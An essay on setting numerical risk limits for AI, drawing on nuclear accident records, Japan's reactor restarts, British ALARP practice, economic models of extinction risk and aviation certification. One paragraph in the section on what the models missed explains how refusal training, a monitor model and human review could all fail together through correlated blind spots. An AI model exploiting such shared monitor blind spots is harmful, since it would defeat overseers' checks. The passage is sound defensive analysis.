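Three accidents have badly damaged large commercial reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. They destroyed five cores, three of them at Fukushima. According to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, the industry had accumulated more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021. Somewhat more than 400 reactors have run each year since then, so the total is probably about 21,000. The calculations below use 20,000, which hardly changes the results.

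At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect one accident so far. The Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate, gives the probability of each possible total. If *m* is the expected number of accidents, the probability of exactly *k* is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. With *m* equal to one, the probability is 36.8% for no accidents, 36.8% for one, and 18.4% for two, which leaves 8% for three or more.

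| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (optimistic end of the 1975 range) | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20,000 (1975 estimate) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC benchmark) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 4,000 (pessimistic end of the 1975 range) | 5 | 88% |

Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years give a best estimate of one per 6,700 reactor-years, three times the 1975 estimate of 5 in 100,000. With three accidents observed, the usual 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.8, or a rate of about 3 to 40 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The 1975 estimate is inside this interval but near its lower end.

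Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year for American water-cooled reactors, and never claimed that the figure applied everywhere. About 100 of these reactors have run for some 45 years, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years, with one core melt. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 20%, so the one that happened does not show that the estimate was wrong.

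The interval also includes the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000, so the record cannot show whether the world's reactors have met it. With three accidents already counted, 95% confidence that the rate is below the benchmark would require about 78,000 reactor-years in total, with no further core melts. At the present pace, the world's reactors would reach that total around 2160.

### Different answers from the same accidents

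After Fukushima, several researchers published their own estimates. Rose and Sweeting (2016) calculated a rate of one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could happen somewhere in the world within a decade. With 440 reactors running, their rate implies about 1.2 accidents in ten years and a 70% chance of at least one. No core melt is known to have happened in the decade since, but this is only weak evidence against their estimate, because their rate implies a 30% chance of no accidents in ten years.

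*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) used a wider definition that included smaller accidents, such as the melting of 50 kg of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969. It counted eight damaged commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one accident rather than three, the rate falls to one per 2,541. Visualizing Energy counts ten events up to 2021, with Fukushima as one, for a rate of one per 1,900.

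Part of the disagreement is about which events to count as accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no public list of nuclear accidents, so Rose and Sweeting relied on lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) explain in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* that a broad definition supplies more data but tells us less about the worst accidents, while a narrow one leaves only Chernobyl and Fukushima, too few for almost any statistical model.

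The choice of model can matter even more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque applied four models to the same ten core melts. The first two assume a constant rate, but the second combines the accident record with an estimate from an earlier PRA. The third lets the rate decline over time as safety improves. The fourth gives recent events more weight by reducing the weight of past evidence by about a fifth each year.

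| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after Fukushima | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% higher |
| Constant rate plus an earlier PRA | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% higher |
| Steady improvement | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times as high |
| More weight on recent events | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44 times as high |

The highest estimate after Fukushima is about 60 times the lowest. Before the accident, two of the models would have put the risk below a threshold of one in 10,000 and two above it. With the accident in the data, only one would have put it below. An AI agreement that set a numerical risk limit but no method for estimating the risk would therefore leave room for a serious dispute, even if everyone accepted the same list of accidents.

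Two French writers, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche, wrongly concluded that a reactor accident in Europe was a certainty. They divided the four reactors destroyed at Chernobyl and Fukushima by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied the result by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, which gave 1.22. That is an expected number of accidents, not a probability. Even at their rate, the chance of at least one accident would be about 70%.

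### Is it fair to pool all reactors?

Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons, lacked a containment building of the kind common in the West, and was designed and operated under the Soviet system. A regulator in another country could reasonably object that an accident there is weak evidence about a modern water-cooled reactor. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list also mixes power stations with experimental reactors from the 1950s and 1960s.

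The accident rate also depends on the era. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) assembled 174 nuclear accidents and incidents since 1946. They found that the rate of events costing more than $20 million fell considerably after Chernobyl, and they expected it to stay at about two to three per 1,000 reactor-years. An average that includes the early accidents therefore overstates the present rate. But a lower accident rate doesn't necessarily mean less total harm, because the worst accidents can dominate the total. Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60% of the cost of damage from all 174 events.

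Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. With so few core melts, neither result is conclusive. Correcting the record for lessons learned also has a drawback, because engineers can fix the particular cause of any accident and then argue that the accident should no longer count. If regulators accepted this argument each time, the record would always look clean.

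Raju tested much bolder claims by manufacturers, who put the CDF of three newer reactor designs at between one and seven per 10 million reactor-years. Starting from the assumption that every rate was equally plausible, he calculated a probability of about 4 × 10^−24 that the true rate for the world's reactors was at or below the lowest of these figures. He also found that even exponential improvements in safety could not realistically reconcile the manufacturers' figures with the record. This is a convincing warning against treating such estimates as established facts, but a less convincing verdict on the new designs, because they had contributed little or nothing to those 15,247 reactor-years.

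Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three, depending on the question. Raju counts three because each reactor also contributed its own operating years to the total. That is right for an average rate, but the Poisson calculation assumes independent events, and the same tsunami caused all three. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting treat this dependence as one of the main problems in analysing the data. Entering the five destroyed cores as independent events would reduce the chance of the observed record under the 1975 estimate from 8% to 0.4%, mostly because the tsunami would be counted three times.

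### What the models missed

The earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started to power the cooling systems. Then the tsunami flooded generators, electrical switchgear and batteries. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors overheated and melted.

Twelve of the plant's 13 backup generators failed. Raju uses this case to show what happens when analysts assume that failures are independent. If each generator independently has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the probability that exactly 12 of the 13 fail is about one in 100 billion. But if a wave high enough to flood them all comes once in 1,000 years, a frequency invented for illustration, the probability of losing them all is at least one in 1,000 a year, which is 100 million times higher.

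The tsunami did more damage than a shared failure of similar parts, because it disabled different safety systems at several reactors and came from the same earthquake that caused the emergency. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) notes that most estimates assume future initiating events are independent of the current state of the reactor's protections. That assumption fails when an earthquake both cuts the power supply and sends a wave into the backup equipment.

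A PRA can include a tsunami, and Rasmussen's team did consider floods. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the team thought. It is hard to estimate how often a rare natural event happens and to trace everything it would damage. A pump's failure rate comes from thousands of tests, but a tsunami that happens once in several centuries may have left only a few traces in the ground or in old documents.

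In Japan, some of the missing knowledge was available before the accident. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that waves higher than ten metres had been documented in the area. This was not known when the plant was designed in the 1960s. It emerged in the 1980s, but neither the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), nor the regulator acted on it. They attribute the regulator's failure to its dependence on the industry. A PRA does not normally include the probability that an operator ignores a new finding and the regulator allows it.

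Estimates for AI could have a similar gap. Suppose a company has three safeguards against a dangerous action: the model's own training to refuse, a second model that monitors it, and human review of the monitor's alarms. If each fails once in 100 cases and the failures are independent, all three would fail together once in a million cases. But a monitor derived from the same model might miss the same dangerous plans that the model fails to refuse, and reviewers who see only the monitor's alarms would never see those plans. All three safeguards could then fail together in close to one in 100 cases.

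### Japan's shutdown and the goals of 2013

After Fukushima, operators shut down Japan's reactors one after another for routine inspections rather than under a single order. They could not restart them, mainly because governors and the public no longer trusted the old rules. Two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, returned to service in 2012 after computer-based stress tests and a political decision. They stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

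In September 2012, a new and more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the old regulator. Its commissioners agreed on numerical safety goals in April 2013:

- Core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years.
- Failure of the containment should happen no more than about once in 100,000 reactor-years.
- An accident that releases more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 should happen no more than about once in a million reactor-years, excluding terrorism.

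Caesium-137 is a radioactive substance that can keep land uninhabitable for decades, and 100 terabecquerels is about a hundredth of what Fukushima released. This third goal was new and addressed the main harm from the accident, the contamination of land and the evacuation of whole towns. The NRC's health objectives do not cover such damage. Japan's previous safety commission had proposed the first two figures in 2006, five years before Fukushima, but they did nothing to improve the plant's defences.

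Operating experience could not realistically confirm that the release goal is being met. Japan's 33 remaining reactors would have to run for about 90,000 years without such an accident to demonstrate a rate below one in a million per reactor-year with 95% confidence. The NRA treated the figures as aims for its own regulation, much as the NRC had in 1986, and did not require operators to prove compliance before restarting reactors.

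### How reactors were allowed to restart

The actual test was a set of rules that took effect in July 2013 and applied to old plants as well as new ones. Operators had to recalculate the strongest earthquake and highest tsunami their plant might face and strengthen the plant to withstand them. They also had to show that no active fault ran under important buildings, protect safety equipment against fire and flooding, and prepare for a long loss of power and a core meltdown. *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (The Japan News, 2026) describes the measures at that plant, on the Sea of Japan, which include a seawall 15 metres above sea level, devices to prevent hydrogen explosions and several backup power sources.

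NRA staff checked each application rule by rule. The operator first needed approval for the plant's basic design and its assumptions about natural hazards, then for the detailed engineering, and finally for its operating procedures, after which came inspections. Sendai 1, in southern Japan, was the first reactor to complete the process. It restarted in August 2015, about two years after its operator applied. Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's chairman at the time, said that approval meant the plant conformed to the rules and that he would not call it safe.

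In November 2024, the NRA refused an application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The operator had to show that the fault was not active and could not do so. The decision did not require a CDF estimate.

Courts also kept reactors from operating. In March 2016, a district court in Otsu ordered the shutdown of Takahama 3, which was running, because the judges considered the operator's safety explanation insufficient. A higher court lifted the order a year later. In 2021, a court in Mito ruled that the Tokai 2 reactor could not operate without workable evacuation plans for the more than 900,000 people within 30 kilometres. The NRA's review does not cover evacuation plans, so a plant could meet every technical rule and still be barred from operating for lack of workable ones.

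In December 2017, the Hiroshima High Court stopped the Ikata 3 reactor because of Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres away that had a gigantic eruption some 90,000 years ago. The judges did not think anyone had shown the danger to be small enough. In September 2018, other judges of the same court cancelled the injunction because they considered such an eruption very unlikely during the plant's lifetime. One eruption in 90,000 years suggests a frequency of about one in 90,000 a year, about ten times the NRA's figure for large releases. However, only some of these eruptions would reach the plant, and an eruption that large would kill many people even if there were no reactor in its path. Even with a frequency estimate, the judges still had to decide which risks society has to tolerate.

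By custom, though not by law, a utility also needs the consent of the prefecture's governor before it restarts a reactor. Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, approved the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in November 2025, and Hokkaido's governor accepted the restart of Tomari 3 a month later, as The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports.

### The position in 2026

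Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was a special case because it belongs to TEPCO, the company that operated Fukushima Daiichi. The NRA approved the basic design of units 6 and 7 in December 2017. In 2021, it prohibited TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant after a series of security failures. In one of them, a worker had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023, and the governor approved the restart almost two years later.

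TEPCO started unit 6 on January 21, 2026, but had to stop it shortly afterwards when an alarm sounded during control rod withdrawal. It restarted the reactor on February 9. In March, a damaged part set off another alarm, which interrupted power generation again. According to The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*, unit 6 began commercial operation on April 16, after the NRA's final checks and nearly two months late.

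TEPCO's reactor was the 15th to return. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the shutdown, 33 remain operable, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant*. Other operators were waiting for decisions on six more. Fifteen years after the accident, most of the 54 were still idle or permanently closed.

Meanwhile, the political case for restarting reactors had grown. In February 2025, the government dropped from its energy plan the aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power. It wants nuclear plants to supply 20% of the country's electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10%. According to The Japan News, this will require most of the 33 reactors. TEPCO's electricity prices were at least 10% higher than those of two utilities in western Japan that had restarted more reactors. The government also wanted to import less gas and coal.

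### What the safety goals contributed

The NRA did use PRA in its reviews. Operators had to identify the most important accident paths at their plant and show that their emergency measures could deal with them. After a restart, they also had to submit periodic safety reports with updated risk estimates. PRA helped determine which problems an operator had to solve, but neither the NRA nor a governor ended a plant's shutdown because a CDF had fallen below one in 10,000.

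The Hamaoka plant illustrates the danger of giving such a figure more authority. The NRA suspended its review of the plant because the operator, Chubu Electric, had falsified seismic data. A PRA based on those data could have met a numerical limit while the plant remained vulnerable to a stronger earthquake. False data can also mislead a rule-based review, but the error is harder to see in a single total that combines the earthquake figures with thousands of others.

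The release goal excludes terrorism, but a counter-terrorism requirement has delayed restarts. The NRA requires a separate facility from which staff can keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack, and an operator that misses the deadline must stop the reactor. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports that unit 7's start will be delayed by more than a year because construction of this facility is behind schedule.

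Negotiators could copy Japan's combination of detailed rules, independent review and political consent in an AI agreement, with risk numbers in a supporting role. The rules would be the hardest part to copy, because the parties would have to write them before the accident they were meant to prevent. Japan's regulator knew how a core melts and had just seen which defences failed, so it could require higher seawalls and waterproof rooms for electrical equipment.

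## Britain's tolerability limits and the ALARP rule

In Japan, judges and governors decided case by case which risks people near a reactor had to tolerate. British regulators have published general limits since 1988. They combine these limits with a legal rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which even an operator that meets the limits must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

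### From a coal mine to nuclear power

The ALARP rule is much older than the limits. The legal charity CASCAIDr explains in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) that the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to comply. In 1949, the Court of Appeal applied these words to the case of a miner named Edwards, who died when the side of a road collapsed.

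In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith described weighing a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing that this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner must therefore take a safety measure even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the reduction in risk.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gave employers in general a duty of this kind. The numbers came later, after Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, and revised it in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry, into a planned reactor at Hinkley Point. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*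 set out the same approach for hazards of all kinds.

HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is.

### The three bands

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What follows |
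|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops or becomes safer, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | The operator applies ALARP and reviews the risk periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more |

HSE based the figures on familiar risks. About 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. HSE argued that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times lower, and the resulting figure of 1 in 10,000 was also the average risk of dying in a road accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home. Like Chauncey Starr, HSE used existing risks as evidence of what people will tolerate, but it left the final judgement on nuclear power to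 Parliament and the public.

HSE adopted a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations, a risk of 1 in 100,000 to any member of the public. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, had proposed this figure as a limit, and HSE thought a new station could broadly achieve it. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

Few industries come close to the limits. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in an accident at work, as did about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). HSE acknowledged that its limits "rarely bite" and described them as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. Most of the pressure on operators to reduce risk comes from the ALARP rule.

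Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still uses the bands, and tolerability of risk is central to its framework for decisions. Its 2020 figures, cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), again put the boundaries for the public at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but now per plant-year. Developers calculate how their designs compare with ONR's numerical objectives. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* does this for the UK EPR reactor, in a chapter on compliance with ALARP (PSA is another name for PRA). A good result can be an important part of the argument that a design satisfies ALARP, but the developer needs other arguments too.

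### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE based its 2001 criterion for societal risk on a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where a large population lived beside oil, gas and chemical installations. After safety improvements, analysts put the yearly chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000. Parliament discussed the analysts' reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Under the criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

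The number of deaths in the criterion has changed. In the 1992 edition, HSE described a study of dangerous goods in transport that also started from Canvey and used the same frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, but for 500 deaths. The 2001 criterion is ten times stricter if the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, as it was in that study.

In 1988, HSE also suggested that one "considerable accident" per 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. In 1992, it replaced this overall limit with one for each plant, partly because governments decide on new stations one at a time. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, since a limit on total risk is of little use to an official who must decide about one system without knowing how many will follow.

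### An ALARP decision worked through

Suppose a chemical plant has a storage tank that would explode about once in 10,000 years and kill 40 people. A neighbour with a 50% chance of dying in such an explosion has a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, which is in the tolerable band. A second shut-off system would cut the frequency to once in 100,000 years and cost £400,000 over the plant's remaining 25 years. Does the company have to install it?

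1. The system prevents 9 explosions per 100,000 years. With 40 deaths in each, that is 0.0036 deaths a year, or 0.09 over 25 years.
2. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, and twice that for deaths from cancer. At £1 million, the benefit is £90,000.
3. The company multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which says how lopsided the comparison must be before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of three, it must spend up to £270,000 and can refuse the system. With a factor of ten, it must spend up to £900,000 and has to install it.

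The £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. It is not the price of a particular person's life. HSE took the figure from the government's appraisals of road schemes.

The answer in this example depends on the disproportion factor, which has no official value. According to HSE, the factor rises with the level of risk, but the courts have never set it, and neither regulators nor companies have wanted them to. HSE expected this to be less of a problem in practice because improvements usually come in distinct steps, and at some point the next step costs far more and reduces risk far less. In most cases, companies follow established good practice, which frontier AI developers have had little time to build up.

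The cost estimate can also be disputed. HSE warned that regulators depend partly on industry for these figures, which may be exaggerated. Under HSE's 2001 rules, a company must subtract a measure's direct savings, such as less lost production, from its cost, but not indirect savings, such as lower insurance premiums. The company also cannot argue that it can't afford the measure.

### A hazard that could kill everyone

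The bands give a strange result for a hazard that would kill everyone at once. If the yearly chance of extinction is just under 1 in a million, each person's risk counts as broadly acceptable. At the upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%. That risk would still count as tolerable if nobody could reasonably reduce it.

The societal criterion seems better suited to such a hazard. To extend it, we need a rule for how the tolerable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Regulators plot frequency against deaths on logarithmic scales, where the rule is a straight line. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2, a hundred times rarer. For a slope of −*a*, the limit for *N* deaths is (1/5,000) × (50/*N*)^*a*.

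Eight billion deaths are 160 million times as many as 50. A slope of −1 lowers the limit by the same factor, to 1 in 800 billion a year, or roughly one in a trillion. This is about 800,000 times stricter than the boundary of the broadly acceptable band.

| Slope | Limit for 8 billion deaths, starting from 50 deaths (2001) | Starting from 500 deaths (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 80 billion |
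| −1.5 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 320 trillion |
| −2 | 1 in 130 quintillion | 1 in 1.3 quintillion |

The slope determines how much weight large accidents get relative to small ones. With a slope of −1, the number of deaths multiplied by the tolerable frequency is always 0.01 a year, so one accident with 5,000 deaths counts the same as a hundred accidents with 50 each. A steeper slope would give large accidents extra weight, but the transport study used −1. One could argue that −1 is too lenient for extinction, because the death count leaves out the generations who would never be born.

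We have good reasons to distrust the whole table. HSE wrote that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Eight billion deaths are also about five million times the casualties in the Canvey estimate. Ministers tolerated the risk from one industrial complex, and we can infer very little from that decision about a hazard so much larger.

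The result also depends on how large an activity the limit covers. The transport study calculated a national figure by multiplying Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous goods by the tonnage handled nationwide. We could scale by population in a similar way. If a site like Canvey has 40,000 neighbours, the world contains 200,000 communities of that size, and 200,000 times the local allowance is 1 in 4 million a year, which is close to the one in a million we started with. The objection is that 200,000 separate communities would not all lose everybody on the same day. Even the committee behind the transport study could not agree on whether its national figure marked the limit of what is tolerable.

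So the extension is not a legitimate application of British policy. It does show that accepting a one-in-a-million risk for each individual may mean treating extinction far more leniently than Britain treats a chemical explosion. Anyone who wants a limit on extinction risk, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell does, would do better to argue for a figure directly. HSE's framework also allows a risk to be refused without a numerical limit. In 2001, HSE wrote that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

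### Why ALARP cannot end a restriction by itself

An operator satisfies the ALARP duty when any further reduction in risk would be unjustifiably expensive, but only for the time being. HSE expects operators to review tolerable risks periodically, since new knowledge or technology may make another measure practicable. Even in the broadly acceptable band, an operator must take any reasonably practicable measure that becomes available. Standards also rise with public expectations. If an AI agreement ended once risks were "as low as reasonably practicable", the parties could meet the condition one year and fail it the next without any change in their systems.

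The rule also assumes that the activity is already permitted. HSE explained that a safety regulator asks only whether the benefits of making a nuclear station safer justify the extra expense, not whether the station's benefits outweigh its costs. Parties deciding whether to lift a ban on AI development have to judge whether the benefits of the development itself outweigh its drawbacks.

For extinction risks, ALARP also conflicts with the bands. At £1 million per prevented death, saving eight billion lives would be worth £8 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction would be worth £8 billion a year, or £80 billion with a disproportion factor of ten. The British value is too high for poorer countries, but the total would still be very large. ALARP would therefore require enormous spending on a risk that, judged by the individual-risk figures, appears to need no further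 effort.

ALARP is more useful as a duty that begins when a restriction ends. A treaty could lift the restriction once risk falls below an upper limit, then require developers to keep reducing it. British nuclear licensing has a similar structure. Operators periodically shut down each reactor for inspection and need the regulator's consent to restart it. They must also justify running it beyond an agreed period. For AI, permission to train or run a system would expire unless its developer justified it again.

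### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and its journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when the benefits of AI are large enough to justify a risk of extinction. He imagines a planner who decides on everyone's behalf how long to use a dangerous but profitable technology. He began a lecture on the subject, summarised by Markus' Academy (2023), with a simple model of this trade-off.

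In its basic case, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. After *T* years, people consume e^(0.1*T*) times as much as today, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01*T*). Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, it equals 6 + 0.1*T* after *T* years. The planner therefore chooses *T* to maximise e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*).

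The best choice is 40 years. By then, people consume 55 times as much as they do today, and there is a 33% chance that everyone has died. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never uses AI.

The answer is just as sensitive to how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is about 4%. At that coefficient, wellbeing can never rise more than a sixth above its present level, so even unlimited wealth could not justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven.

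If AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner tolerates a much higher total risk, because the planner is then weighing lives lost against lives saved.

*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* points to two of the model's assumptions: that society can make a collective decision about AI, which its author calls "a big if", and that the planner maximises the population's total wellbeing. The first is a serious problem for a treaty, because a government that expects its rivals to go ahead cannot decide for everyone as the planner does. The simple model also treats the yearly risk as known and constant, which leaves no reason to wait for better safety research. Tom Houlden extended the model to include a pause in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). In August 2025, he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the code corrected, a pause is the best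 choice in some cases.

Jones (2025) has since turned to a question closer to ALARP in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, which uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison. The United States effectively gave up about 4% of its national income to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. A country that thinks AI is at least as dangerous would need a reason to spend much less on reducing the risk.

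### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life rather than economic growth, and considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

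This is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom does not propose it as a policy. The figure also depends heavily on the medical assumption. If success added only 20 years, it would be one in three.

A calculation in which the risk falls while people wait is more relevant to a lift condition. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. On Bostrom's basic assumptions, it is best to wait about nine years and then launch with a remaining risk of about 19%. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is longer if people discount the future or dislike risking their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence is much better. In many versions of the model, it is best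 to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system.

Bostrom's figures also allow a rough ALARP calculation for a ban. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the extinction risk by at least 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. A disproportion factor of ten would reduce this to 0.08 points. But such a factor is usually justified on the grounds that safety should count for more than money, and this comparison is between lives and other lives.

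Critics object mostly to what Bostrom leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people. A commenter in the paper's online discussion complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. Bostrom had planned a second analysis that would give weight to future generations, but he set it aside and wrote that it might never get done.

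The omission greatly affects the number. If future generations count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of eight billion people, while a delay of a few decades would take little from those generations. Not all models of this kind support risks as high as Bostrom's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports surprise at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and suggests that selfish actors would accept more.

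These figures are far above anything in the British framework because they include an explicit weight for the benefits of AI, while HSE's societal limit applies regardless of how much a chemical plant benefits its neighbours. Negotiators who agree on every risk estimate but disagree about AI's benefits could therefore want limits that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Bostrom's model does support basing a lift condition on test results rather than a fixed date. When he adds safety tests, the planner does better by launching early after repeated passes and waiting after failures than by following any fixed launch date. He assumes that a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a given test 10% of the time, and one with a 20% chance fails 20% of the time. Such tests identify very dangerous systems, but they cannot reliably distinguish between these two and would not help show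 that a risk is below one in a million.

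## Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule and the return of the Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, aviation regulators have held that a system failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. No test programme can confirm that a design meets this limit. Engineers can calculate whether its hardware does, but have no accepted way to do the same for its software.

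### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators developed the figure while certifying Concorde, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular in which the US Federal Aviation Administration advises manufacturers on showing that aircraft systems are safe. The regulators reasoned as follows:

1. In the 1960s, a severe accident happened about once per million flight hours.
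2. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every possible failure to check this total was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours.

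A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as total loss of pitch control, whatever combination of faults causes it. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and kept the same values when it revised the circular in August 2024.

Like Starr and HSE, the British regulators started from the risks of their time. The weakest step in their calculation is the assumption that an aircraft has 100 failure conditions, a convenient round number. If it had 1,000, each could meet its limit while together they caused one accident per million hours, as many as all causes combined in the 1960s. Parties to an AI agreement who wanted to divide a total risk this way would first have to guess how many routes to catastrophe exist.

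Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would still have about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures over that period.

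### How the FAA uses the number

The law requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", without giving a number. The FAA takes this to mean that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. The numerical limits are guidelines for judging whether a design meets the requirement. Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often.

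| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
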